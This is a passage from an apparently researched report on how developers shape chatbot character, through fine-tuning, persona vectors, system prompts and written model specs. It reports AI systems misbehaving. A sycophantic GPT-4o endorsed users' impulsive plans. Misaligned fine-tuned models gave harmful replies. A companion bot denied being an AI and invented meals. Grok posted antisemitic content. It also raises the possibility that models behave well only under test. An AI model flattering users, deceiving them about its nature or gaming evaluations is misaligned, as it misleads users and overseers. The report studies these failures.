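Expert testers also spent time talking with the model. Some said it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to withhold the update based on these impressions alone, despite favourable results from automated evaluations and A/B tests. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), in a blog post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thinks the biggest mistake in the episode was that OpenAI put those results ahead of its testers' impressions.

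The record supports that criticism, with a qualification. OpenAI could have delayed the release to investigate a warning that something was wrong, but it overrode the warning, so the release was a design choice. But the testers had not predicted that the model would endorse users' angry or impulsive plans, so the company did not knowingly release a model with that behaviour. It also appears not to have foreseen how changes that looked beneficial individually would combine.

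The combined effect of the changes may have been hard to predict, but the absence of a sycophancy test is less excusable, because OpenAI could have measured sycophancy in the finished model before giving it to everyone. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. Research teams were working on mirroring and emotional reliance, but none of that work had become part of the checks before release.

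OpenAI monitored the model for two days after releasing the update, changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the worst effects, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The full rollback took around 24 hours, and by then users could already have acted on some of the new version's advice. The company said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

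### Side effects of training a single trait

The GPT-4o update combined many changes, so it is hard to isolate which of them caused its effects. In controlled experiments, researchers have changed one thing at a time and still found effects on unrelated behaviour. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to behave badly in one narrow way also behaves badly in others. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several models on replies containing computer code with security flaws. As expected, the models then wrote insecure code, but they also gave toxic and otherwise harmful replies to general questions unrelated to programming. The effects were strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming.

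As controls, Betley and colleagues trained some models on secure code and others on insecure code that the conversation presented as educational. Neither group developed the problem, so flawed code alone was not enough to cause the wider change. The change seems to have depended on the implication that an assistant was giving people unsafe code without a good reason, which fits the persona selection model.

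Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) reports a similar effect from training on mistaken answers to maths questions. The trained model showed malice, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Wrong answers can get into training data by accident, so ordinary developers have more reason to worry about this result than about the one from insecure code. However, the researchers built the data to produce bad traits, and accidental errors in a large, mostly accurate dataset might have a much weaker effect.

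Emergent misalignment was emergent in the sense used here when Betley and colleagues found it, because nobody had specified the behaviour and the training data gave no obvious reason to expect it. Developers now know that fine-tuning can have this kind of side effect. They may be unable to predict which trait will change, but they can test for changes outside the task they trained the model on.

#### Training models to be warm

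Companies have better reasons to train models to be warm than to write insecure code. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested what else warmth training changes. They told GPT-4o to rewrite chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style, like that of the user's "closest and most supportive friend", without changing any facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies: Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o. The dataset contained 1,617 conversations with 3,667 replies, according to the study's preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025).

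The team then asked the original and warm models about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got 4 to 35% of questions wrong, depending on the task. The warm versions made more errors on all four tasks, from 4.9 percentage points more on general knowledge to 8.6 more on medicine. On questions with nothing added, the average increase was 7.43 points. This is smaller than the 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract.

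Errors rose further when the question included personal remarks. If the user expressed sadness, the gap in error rates between warm and original models grew to 11.9 percentage points. If the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. In one of the paper's examples, a user who feels down asks whether the Earth is flat and says they think it is. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one expresses sympathy and agrees.

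Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models gave shorter replies, but length accounted for little of the difference in error rates. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, direct and emotionally neutral. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals to 13 points lower. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test, and they refused harmful requests at similar rates. A company that relied only on these tests would therefore have found almost nothing wrong with its warmer model.

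Adding a system prompt that asked for warmth had similar but weaker and less consistent effects on the two models the researchers tried. This makes it less likely that a peculiarity of fine-tuning caused the whole problem. But all five models date from 2024, and the rewriting instructions asked for extreme warmth, including validating the user's feelings. A commercial developer with more data and additional rewards for accuracy might do better. Ibrahim and colleagues accept this, but expect many makers of companion apps to use simple methods like theirs.

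*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026), a later paper, disputes part of this explanation. It compares versions of a model trained on the same conversations and attributes much of the lost accuracy to the conversations themselves, which differ from the model's earlier training data, rather than to the warm rewriting. However, the cold models in the earlier study trained on the same conversations and lost little accuracy, which is evidence against this account. The cold models are an imperfect control, because their training replies were direct and focused on information, and this style may have protected accuracy enough to hide any harm from the conversations.

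The newer paper also found that rewarding empathy in reinforcement learning made models more empathetic but weakened their recall of facts and their honesty about users' beliefs. Training that adapted the tone to the task worked better against sycophancy, while explicit training for warmth produced more consistent gains in empathy. A developer who wants a warmer chatbot should therefore expect some risk to accuracy, but has to measure that risk on its own model because neither study can show how large it would be there.

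Making a model less sycophantic has side effects too. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models, including the recent Kimi K3, in 500 conversations of several turns. In 390 the risk was undue agreement, and in the other 110 the user deserved some validation. With their ordinary settings, the models were often sycophantic and rarely cold. An instruction to stick to the facts reduced sycophancy in all eight, but the models then failed more often to give validation when the user deserved it. About half of these new failures were severe. The study changed the instructions and not the training, so it does not replicate the work on warmth, but it shows that developers also struggle to adjust agreement and kindness separately in newer models.

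### Training a whole character

Some developers train for a whole set of traits at once. In *An Introduction to Character Training*, a lecture from his course on post-training, Lambert describes this as using familiar methods to build traits, values and manner into the model itself, so that they persist across conversations. Companies have commercial reasons to do this training carefully. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, users' protests led the company to restore it for paying customers within about a day.

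Lambert quotes one of the few public descriptions of the process, from Amanda Askell of Anthropic. She wrote descriptions of the traits that Claude should have. For each trait, the model generated relevant questions that people might ask it, wrote several responses, and ranked them by how well they fitted the description. The model was then trained on those rankings, without human ratings. The developer therefore writes the trait, but the model's rankings determine what counts as expressing it. If Anthropic asks for curiosity and the model ranks replies with many follow-up questions highest, training will produce follow-up questions. Lambert also quotes Anthropic's statement that the work "relies on human researchers closely checking how each trait changes the model's behavior."

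Outsiders can examine a public version of the method, *Open Character Training*, by Maiya, Bartsch, Lambert and Hubinger (2025). The team wrote descriptions of several characters, generated pairs of better and worse replies for DPO, and added examples in which the model reflected on its own character. Fine-tuning gave the most durable result. When the team told the models to break out of character, the fine-tuned ones kept expressing their traits, those given a character by a system prompt dropped it easily, and changes to the models' internal activity worked inconsistently from one model to another.

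Durability is useful to a developer who wants the same character every time, but it also means that an unwanted trait may survive an instruction to drop it. The team also tested how character training changed models' preferences among about 150 traits. They told models to adopt one of two traits without saying which they had chosen, then had another model judge which trait each of 25,000 responses expressed. Character training made the models' preferences stronger, both for and against traits. Different starting models also ended up with similar characters, which suggests that developers can predict the method's outcome to some extent.

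In one of Lambert's examples, sarcastic, caring, casual, protective and poetic versions of Llama 3.1 8B were asked where to buy steroids. All of them refused, each in its own style. The warm models studied by Ibrahim and colleagues also kept refusing harmful requests, but their answers to factual questions became less accurate. An assessor would therefore need to test the accuracy of the caring and sarcastic versions before concluding that only their style had changed.

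Lambert, who took part in the open project, says that character training remained largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid-2026. He also says the public cannot see whether companies train their models to match the documents they publish. An outside assessor can therefore test the finished model's character but usually cannot trace a trait to the decision that produced it.

### Training a model to sound less human

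Developers can also use preference training to reduce human-like language. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, first needed a way to measure it. Their measure, HumT, uses the older language model GPT-2 to compare how probable a text is after "He said" or "She said" with how probable it is after "It said":

HumT = log [ P(text after "He said" or "She said") / P(text after "It said") ]

"Hello!" gets a positive score because people are more likely than things to say it, while computer code gets a negative score. Ibrahim and colleagues measured warmth with a related score from the same paper. That score compares phrases such as "The friend said" and "The stranger said".

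By this measure, chatbot replies sounded less human than people's replies to the same prompts but more human than ordinary web text. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the tone comes from post-training and not from the web text used in pretraining. This seems to conflict with the evidence that human-like behaviour comes from pretraining, but the comparison is too indirect to settle this. Web text includes product pages and encyclopaedia articles, and a model continuing a conversation would sound more personal than those even without post-training. Both explanations could also be true, since pretraining could give a model the ability to write in a personal voice and post-training could make it use that voice more often.

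The researchers expected that people might prefer a less human-like tone. In five datasets of people's choices between pairs of replies, the preferred replies were on average slightly less human-like. The largest difference was 4%, in a dataset with many conversations about contested values, though for greetings in that dataset the preferred replies were about 3% more human-like. These small average differences don't rule out a preference for human-like replies among users who want a companion, and the datasets mostly concern general-purpose assistants.

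Cheng and colleagues developed a training method called DumT, for which they selected 500 pairs of replies where people had preferred the less human-like one. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on these pairs using DPO, which took about three hours on one graphics processor. On 3,565 test prompts, the new model had a lower average HumT score than both the original and a comparison model trained on 500 random preference pairs. The new model dropped pleasantries, quips and follow-up questions.

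The new model scored better than the original on a benchmark's tests of difficult chat, reasoning and safety, but worse on its ordinary chat test. The researchers argue that the ordinary test favours a human-like tone, since it counts "Sure, I can help with that!" as part of a better answer. They also asked people to choose between the two models' replies to 500 prompts where the new model sounded clearly less human. People chose the new model's reply 40% of the time and the original's 36%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some found the plainer replies clearer and more honest about what a machine is, while others missed the friendliness. On this evidence, the change did little to reduce the model's popularity with users of a general assistant.

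The experiment shows that a developer can reduce human-like tone with little effort, at least in a small model. It is weaker evidence about claims of feeling. HumT scores only the first 300 characters of a reply, so a declaration of love at the end of a long message would not affect the score. Cheng and colleagues also warn that their measure covers only tone, and only in English as reflected in GPT-2's mostly American training text. Testing whether DumT makes claims of feeling rarer would require counting them directly, in the emotional conversations where they are most likely.

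### Controlling traits inside the model

Developers who can inspect a model's internal activity have another way to measure and adjust its traits. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* starts with a trait, such as sycophancy, and a short description of it. Software generates prompts that encourage the trait and prompts that discourage it, then records the model's internal activity as numbers while it replies. The persona vector is the average activity for replies that show the trait minus the average for replies that do not. Adding the vector to the model's activity while it writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

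The researchers tested this on two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the models on data that produced malice, sycophancy or false information, then subtracted the vector for that trait while the trained model generated text. This reversed the change in character but lowered the models' general ability.

The researchers got better results in their tests when they instead added the unwanted vector during training and removed it afterwards, a procedure they compare to a vaccine. Because the vector already supplied the bad trait, training changed the model less in that direction. The models kept their good behaviour with little or no loss on a general knowledge test.

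Persona vectors can also help a developer inspect data before training. The researchers measured how strongly each reply in a large collection of real conversations pointed towards a trait. Models trained on the replies that scored highest for sycophancy became the most sycophantic. The method flagged some examples that a human reader or another language model might have missed, including requests for romantic or sexual role-play, which activated the sycophancy vector. If that holds in larger models, a company that trains a companion chatbot on romantic conversations might make it more sycophantic, even if those conversations contain no obvious flattery.

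Like other tests, the method can detect only traits that somebody has named beforehand. Anthropic concentrated on three traits and ran further experiments on politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. A developer who checked only these could miss a change in possessiveness, for example. The results also come from small models, and commercial models are usually far larger.

Newer work extends this kind of control to somewhat larger models. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes reliance shaping, a method that limits what a model comes to rely on internally during training. The researchers applied it during DPO, which otherwise made their models both more capable and more sycophantic. On three versions of the open model OLMo, with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, the method kept nearly all of the gains in ability, while sycophancy stayed close to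 its level before DPO. The result was least certain for the largest model, where ordinary DPO had increased sycophancy less. Like persona vectors, the method requires access to the model's internals, so a deployer that rents a model through another company's interface generally cannot use it.

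## Written rules, system prompts and product features

A company that rents a model still controls the software around it and the instructions it receives. These controls vary in reliability. Product features work as specified because they are ordinary software. Output filters work only on the messages they detect. System prompts usually shift behaviour in the intended direction, but the company has to measure by how much. Published behaviour documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's constitution, affect a model only once the developer trains the model on them or puts them in a prompt.

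### Features and filters

A company can give a chatbot a name, a face and a voice, decide whether it stores earlier chats, turn notifications on or off, and end a session after an hour. Age limits are less dependable. The software can apply a rule for under-18s exactly, but only to accounts the company has identified as belonging to minors, and a birth date typed by the user is poor evidence of age. Any legal rule that depends on age, such as New York's ban on certain outputs to minors, has the same weakness.

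A feature that works as designed may still not have the intended effect on users. *Resisting Humanization* (Rossi, Huyskes and Jorgensen, 2026) describes Little Window, a chatbot that the charity Chayn launched in 2017 for survivors of gender-based violence. It answered questions, pointed people to pages on the charity's website, and displayed notices that it was not a person. When Chayn reviewed the chat logs in 2020, it found that many distressed users still thought they were talking to a human, and it took the chatbot offline that April. The chat format and the users' distress may have been enough to cause the mistake, since Little Window predated today's generative chatbots and lacked their fluency.

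Chayn's newer tool, Survivor AI, helps people ask online platforms to take down intimate images shared without consent. It uses a language model but has no chat, and it shows users which steps involve the model. Rossi and colleagues, one of whom worked with the charity on its AI guidelines, present this as principled restraint, but they don't measure whether users understand the new tool better. Still, removing the chat is the most reliable way to stop a chatbot from telling a distressed person that it cares about them.

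Companies that want to keep the conversation can filter the model's replies. A filter checks each reply after the model has written it and before the user sees it, so it can work even if nobody knows why the model wrote the reply. When Grok posted antisemitic messages on X in July 2025, xAI said it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts, according to Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025). A filter can look for hate speech in a single message, but a human-like manner is harder to filter because it builds up from tone, timing and many small signs of interest.

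### What a prompt adds to a model

System prompts can change a chatbot's whole manner, but they combine with habits the model already has. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) built a companion called Day, which generated its replies with Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025. They asked 22 adults to chat with Day, and participants averaged roughly nine sessions over about 26 days.

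The system prompt instructed Day to keep a consistent character, refer to past conversations, write casually like a friend, show curiosity about the participant's life and present itself as human. Participants knew from the consent form that they would be talking to a chatbot. None of the instructions covered emotional responses, natural turn-taking or mirroring of the user's language, which Yun and colleagues attribute to the model. Fifteen of the 22 participants appreciated how Day matched their tone, which the researchers had not requested.

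Yun and colleagues base this division on the wording of the prompt. They did not test Day with individual instructions removed, and an instruction to pass as a human friend may well produce sympathy and mirroring without mentioning either. But an assessor who read only the prompt would have missed several of Day's most noticeable behaviours, whether they came from the model or the prompt.

Memory was also only partly under the researchers' control. Ordinary software stored the chats, but before each session a second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the whole history and wrote a profile of the participant, a selection of memories and a list of goals for the next conversation. The researchers chose these three categories, but the model generated their contents. One profile described a participant's "deep-seated guilt" and included a guess about how it affected their relationships.

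The researchers also gave Day one of two strategies, either to stay on a subject and ask probing questions or to act bored and change the subject. They switched strategies during the study, so 18 of the 22 participants talked to both versions. Eleven participants said that Day sometimes seemed to have its own agenda. In a sense they were right, since the hidden instructions contained goals. But participants often misjudged where a behaviour came from. One thought Day had learned that they didn't want to go deeper, but that version of Day never went deeper with anyone.

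The researchers had trouble tracing some behaviours too. Day occasionally refused requests, and they could not tell whether the refusals came from Anthropic's safety training or from instructions Anthropic had added. When a participant asked Day to say "partner" instead of "boyfriend", Day kept saying "boyfriend", explaining that "partner" felt too formal. Neither strategy called for this. A deployer investigating a complaint about such a reply would know its own prompt but not what the model's developer had contributed.

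The instruction to seem human produced some of the least popular replies. Five participants objected when Day claimed to have done physical things, such as making coffee. When another asked how an AI could eat pizza, Day denied being an AI. The researchers had not written these falsehoods, but anyone who tells a model to pass as a person should expect it to invent physical experiences. The participants were mostly in their twenties and joined through acquaintances, so the counts show some possible reactions but are weak evidence of how common those reactions are.

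### When human-likeness does not bring trust

Even if a company succeeds in making a chatbot more human-like, it can't assume that users will trust it more. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,400 people, 400 each in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. Participants talked with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food, and knew that it was an AI.

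Each person used one of four versions of the chatbot, which combined two designs with two levels of sociability. The human-like design had a personal name, a human icon, informal language with emojis, replies of varying length and delays like those of someone typing. The machine-like design had a robot icon and gave quick, neutral replies. The sociable chatbot was warm and empathetic, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style, while the less sociable one kept to facts and tasks. The researchers set sociability through the system prompt, but the design factor mixed prompt instructions with interface features, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of an emoji in the text from that of the chatbot's name.

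People rated the chatbot with both human-like treatments 0.39 points more human-like on a five-point scale than the plainest version. Each treatment alone raised the rating by about half as much. Ratings of the chatbot's intelligence, competence and consciousness did not change significantly.

People also engaged more with the most human-like version, by about a quarter of a standard deviation as measured by their messages. Part of this increase may have been unplanned, because the human-like chatbot wrote longer replies without being told to, and users may have written more in return.

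Making the AI more human-like did not increase participants' trust in it. The researchers measured trust with a game in which participants could entrust between 0 and 100 points to the AI, with real money at stake. Participants entrusted almost the same amounts to the most and least human-like versions, and further tests indicated that any difference was probably small. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that users trust a system when they think it is competent and shares their goals, and the treatments had changed neither belief.

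The averages may hide opposite reactions in different countries. In Brazil, human-like versions made people more willing to use the chatbot again, more likely to see it as a friend and, by their own account, more trusting. In Japan, the human-like design without the added warmth had the opposite effect on all three. With about 100 people per version in each country, these results are exploratory, and the researchers warn against drawing firm conclusions about individual countries. A few minutes of talk about food is also a weak test of what happens when someone confides in a companion chatbot for months. The study is good evidence that a warmer prompt doesn't always raise trust, but it doesn't show that companion apps are safe.

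### The Grok incident of July 2025

A few lines in a system prompt can also have effects far from what developers intended. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation of why Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". The company said that a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July added outdated instructions to those Grok received. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot on X.

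*groks instructies*, a web page with an unofficial copy of the full statement, lists about a dozen added instructions. Most are mundane, such as replying in the language of the post and not promising to change a user's account. xAI says it traced the trouble to three lines by running experiments, including ablations, in which engineers remove one part of a system at a time. In those lines, Grok was told that it was not afraid to offend people who were politically correct, that it should understand the tone of a post and reflect that in its response, and that it should reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging.

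None of these lines mentions Jews or Hitler. xAI said they led Grok to prioritize engaging replies over its core values and to reinforce any views a user had already expressed in the thread. An instruction to match a post's tone is harmless when the post is a holiday photo, but following it in reply to a hateful post means adding more hate. Participants in the Day study liked much the same kind of mirroring. A developer who tested such an instruction on friendly conversations would probably have seen only its benefits.

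xAI says that it normally tests Grok's prompt together with the model before release, using a range of the types of people who post on X. It does not explain how the added instructions got past these checks. They arrived through a change in the code around the model, which itself stayed the same, and a company that reserves its most thorough tests for new models could easily miss such a change.

xAI could diagnose the problem more easily than if a faulty training run had caused it. Engineers can delete a line from a prompt, rerun the same posts and compare the replies within hours, and xAI published its explanation within days. OpenAI would have had to retrain GPT-4o to isolate the cause of its sycophancy. xAI also fixed the problem simply by deleting the instructions, but people had already read the system's posts.

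The explanation comes from the company responsible, which has published no results from its experiments and had reason to blame outdated code. Axios reports that on 5 July, two days before the update, Grok had already written that Jewish people "dominate leadership" in Hollywood studios. The update can't explain that post, so something already in the model or its earlier instructions must have contributed to it. The three lines may have made an existing tendency much worse instead of creating it.

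A week later, xAI changed the new Grok 4's system prompt to correct a behaviour that the company had apparently never requested (The Decoder, *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*, 2025). When users asked for its opinion, the model sometimes inferred that it should agree with xAI or Elon Musk, and searched X for Musk's views. Changing the prompt is quick, but it leaves the tendency in the model, and the new instruction may have side effects.

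### How a behaviour document reaches a model

The Model Spec and Claude's constitution are much longer than most system prompts and affect behavior less directly. A chatbot does not normally look up its developer's published rules while answering, so the developer has to turn the text into training material. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* names two ways of doing this: character training, in which the model ranks its own replies against written traits, and deliberative alignment.

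In 2024, OpenAI described deliberative alignment, a method of training a model to reason about written rules before replying. Developers first give the model requests together with the relevant rules, and it writes out its reasoning about the rules before each reply. A second model, which is also given the rules, grades the results, and the developers keep those with high grades. They then remove the rules from the requests and train the model on these examples, so that it learns to recall the rules without being shown them. Further training rewards replies that the second model rates as compliant.

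Training a model to follow written rules can fail at every stage. The sample requests cover only some situations, the grader may misapply a rule, and other rewards may encourage behavior that breaks it. The Model Spec's rule against sycophancy did not prevent the sycophantic GPT-4o update, but it gave outsiders a standard for judging the failure.

### How well models follow their documents

Researchers have begun to measure compliance by turning a document of written rules into many test questions and using language models to grade the answers. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested models against documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with 20 prompts for each rule. When each company's own model graded the replies, Anthropic's models complied 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. The Google rules were written in 2022 for Sparrow, an earlier chatbot, so Google's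 score is weak evidence about the effect of training on the document. The models tested, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old.

*How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* tested newer models under more pressure. It split Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable statements and the Model Spec into 197, then had an automated tester try to provoke violations over several turns. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, wrote four questions for each rule, ranging from a direct request to an adversarial one, and reported separately on binding rules, which are worded with terms such as "must".

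| Model | Document | Violations | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | Claude's constitution | 15.0% | *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (early 2026) | Claude's constitution | 2.0% | Same |
| GPT-4o (2024) | Model Spec | 11.7% | Same |
| GPT-5.2, medium reasoning (December 2025) | Model Spec | 3.6% | Same |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) | Claude's constitution, binding rules | 0 of 88 questions | Rhodes and Singer |
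| GPT-4o (August 2024) | Model Spec, binding rules | 58 of 160 questions (36.2%) | Same |

Newer models clearly do better in the first audit. The audit could not establish from outside whether the gains came from training on the documents, better post-training in general, or models recognising that they were being tested. The last possibility would be the most troubling for an assessor, because the figures would be too optimistic if models behaved well only under test.

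GPT-4o's violation rate is three times as high in the second test as in the first, so a percentage means little without the method behind it. Rhodes and Singer counted only binding rules, and they acknowledge that their software dropped some qualifications when it extracted rules, which inflates the number of violations. When they had two other models regrade a sample, GPT-4o's violation rate was 22.5% with one and 42.5% with the other, but the ranking of the tested models hardly changed. An assessor can therefore use such tests more confidently to compare models than to estimate how often a given model breaks rules.

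The version of GPT-4o that Rhodes and Singer tested was also sixteen months older than the Model Spec they used, so OpenAI could not have trained it on that text. GPT-5.5, released four months after the document, is a fairer test. On a matched set of questions, it broke 31.7% of the binding rules, compared with 41.5% for GPT-4o. Two Claude models broke 22.0% and 23.2%, although Anthropic has no reason to train its models on OpenAI's rules. The main grader was a Claude model, but Rhodes and Singer checked for favouritism and found little sign of it. General training in good conduct may improve compliance as much as training on a particular document does.

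One result from Ahmed and colleagues suggests that a developer's written rules do affect how its models behave. OpenAI's Model Spec asks for refusals of about one sentence, without preaching. GPT models followed this rule well, while most others did not, including Claude models that complied better with the Model Spec overall. This style rule is a better test of a document's influence than a rule against helping terrorists, because other companies have no reason to share it, while every major developer trains its models to refuse to help terrorists.

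Scoring each company's model against its own document is also unfair to the company whose rules are harder to follow. Every model that Rhodes and Singer tested did better on Claude's constitution than on the Model Spec, even Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has no connection with either document. A company could improve its score by publishing a vaguer document.

Sometimes the rule itself is flawed. Under OpenAI's rule on preventing imminent harm, models were supposed to give a disclaimer and generic advice without details. Ahmed and colleagues found that the graders therefore marked models as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR, which could save a life. Training a model to follow that wording more closely might raise its compliance score but make the product more dangerous.

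#### When instructions conflict

Developers can also specify whose instructions take priority. The Model Spec ranks OpenAI's most basic rules above the instructions of the company building the product, and that company's instructions above the user's. Claude's constitution similarly gives operators, the businesses that build on Claude, more authority than users, within limits. For example, an operator may give Claude another name and personality, but Claude should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know.

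*How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* found that newer models' remaining violations clustered in cases where an operator had imposed a persona and the user asked whether they were talking to an AI. The others mainly involved invented figures and irreversible actions by models working as agents. Day's reply about the pizza is an example of the persona conflict, although the participant had agreed to talk to a chatbot, so the question may not have been sincere.

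Adversarial questions affect some models far more than others. In Rhodes and Singer's test, GPT-4o's score for meeting its obligations, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.21 lower on adversarial questions than on direct ones, while the scores of two Claude models barely changed. The test used single questions, so it did not measure how instructions can also become less effective over many turns. A deployer that relies on its supplier's published rules should test them together with its own prompt, because the model's instructions come from both companies.

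### Should a chatbot deny having feelings?

People disagree about whether developers should use written rules, system prompts and product features to stop AI systems from claiming to have feelings. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's consumer AI business, argued that they should in an August 2025 essay, *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*. He argues that a system could seem conscious without being so if it combined fluent language, an empathetic personality, a long memory and claims about its own experience. He expects that many users would then believe it was conscious, become attached to it, and campaign for its rights and welfare. He sees no evidence that present systems are conscious and thinks these reactions would harm users and distract society from people's needs. He therefore wants developers to build assistants that do not claim to suffer, feel jealousy or wish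 to go on living, and that sometimes remind users that they are talking to an AI.

Suleyman's proposal assumes that seemingly conscious AI will not emerge by accident, but only if somebody engineers it by combining these capabilities. The Day study supports his concern but makes this assumption harder to accept. One participant felt bad for Day and began treating it differently because it seemed to be telling them it had feelings. The researchers had asked for a human-sounding friend but had not specified emotional responses.

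In an earlier experiment, in 2024, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had 1,100 people in ten countries talk with GPT-4o for about four minutes. The system prompt barred it from pretending to be human or claiming emotions, and participants knew it was a chatbot. Even so, 75% rated it as conscious. Asked an open question about what had made it seem human or not, participants mostly mentioned the flow of the conversation, its grasp of their perspective and its speed, and fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness.

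These two results are hard to reconcile. The rating may exaggerate what people believed, because the questionnaire suggested the idea to them and some may have taken "conscious" to mean little more than attentive. If most users did think the chatbot was conscious, however, banning claims of feeling would not be enough to change that impression. A developer would also have to make the conversation less fluent or less responsive, which few would do willingly.

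The main argument against training a chatbot to deny having feelings is that nobody knows whether the denial is true. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic writes that it could train Claude to confidently deny having any moral status, but that the evidence does not justify such confidence. OpenAI takes a similar position in its Model Spec, under which the assistant should neither claim nor rule out subjective experience, and should not raise the subject itself. Training a model to give a flat denial would also conflict with training it to be honest, because it would reward the model for expressing certainty that the developer lacks.

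Under the persona selection model, training an AI to deny having feelings could also backfire by making its character a liar. This argument depends on developers having less control than Suleyman believes, since training one sentence could change the character that says it. The experiments on insecure code make such a side effect plausible, but nobody has yet demonstrated it for denials of feeling. Researchers could test for it by training otherwise identical models either to deny feelings or to call the question open, then comparing how honest they are about other things. Until then, the prediction is reason enough to test denials before release, but not to rule them out.

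The risk of teaching a model to lie also depends on the method. An output filter that removes "I'm jealous" does not train the model, so it cannot teach it to lie. A developer can also stop rewarding emotional claims without rewarding denials. Suleyman might still object that an assistant is too suggestive if it says it may or may not have feelings, but such an assistant would meet much of his demand because it would not beg users to stay or tell them it was hurt.

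Claims about having a body are easier to handle, because a developer can forbid them without taking a position on whether chatbots have feelings. No theory of consciousness implies that a chatbot has eaten lunch. One participant in the Day study wished the chatbot had said it couldn't eat lunch because it wasn't human. She said the invented meal was supposed to make the conversation more immersive but had made it less so.

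## Changes in behaviour over long conversations

Each time the user writes, the software sends the language model the conversation so far, or as much of it as fits, because the model does not store the chat between replies. The company writes its system prompt before the conversation starts, but after fifty messages the prompt may be a small part of the text the model is continuing. The rest comes from the user and the model's earlier replies.

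### How each reply feeds into the next

The model draws its third reply in a chat, r₃, from these probabilities:

P(r₃ | s, u₁, r₁, u₂, r₂, u₃)

Here s is the system prompt, u₁ to u₃ are the user's messages, and r₁ and r₂ are the model's first two replies. The developer controls s and trained the model that supplies the probabilities. The user writes u₂ after reading r₁, and u₃ after reading r₂. The first reply therefore influences the third both as part of the text that the model continues and through its effect on what the user wrote.

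A conversation can develop in ways that neither the developer nor the user decided in advance. Suppose a user mentions a bad day, and the chatbot replies that it is glad she turned to it. She answers that nobody else listens to her. The chatbot's next reply is likely to be more intimate than its first, and her next message may be more intimate too. Another user might respond to the same first reply by asking for help with an essay, and the conversation would probably turn into a writing lesson.

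The developer's instructions can also lose influence as the chat grows. Li and colleagues, cited in *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), found that models kept to the persona in their system prompt much less closely within a few turns. They attributed this to "attention decay", in which the model gives less weight to the prompt as other text accumulates.

Stored memory extends the loop across sessions. In the Day study, a second model read each participant's earlier chats and wrote a profile and a list of goals for the next conversation. A companion app might save the sentence "the user and her companion are engaged", and the model would then receive it before she typed anything in the next session. Summaries also leave out context, so if the engagement was a joke or a scene the user wanted to play once, the saved sentence may present it as fact. A developer can let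 users read and delete such entries, or stop the software from saving anything about romance. But the user still remembers the engagement and can bring it back into the conversation by mentioning it.

### Movement away from the assistant persona

Lu and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, found a way to measure how far a model moves from its usual character during a conversation. Their method resembles the one for persona vectors but measures a whole character instead of a single trait. They used the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

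They first had each model play 275 characters, including an editor, a consultant, a ghost and a leviathan. Five system prompts for each character and 240 questions produced 1,200 answers per character. Another model judged whether each answer was in character, and the team discarded those that were not. They averaged the model's internal activity over the remaining answers to get a vector for each character. They did the same for answers that the model gave as itself. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two:

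Assistant Axis = average activity as itself − average activity across the characters it fully played

A new reply's position on this axis is a single number. A high number means the model's internal activity resembles its activity when answering as the ordinary assistant.

A subtraction like this always produces a direction, whether or not it means anything, so the team also looked for the direction along which the characters differed most from each other. In all three models, that direction ran from roles such as analyst or reviewer to roles such as bard or ghost. It closely matched the axis, and the ordinary assistant lay almost at the edge of the range.

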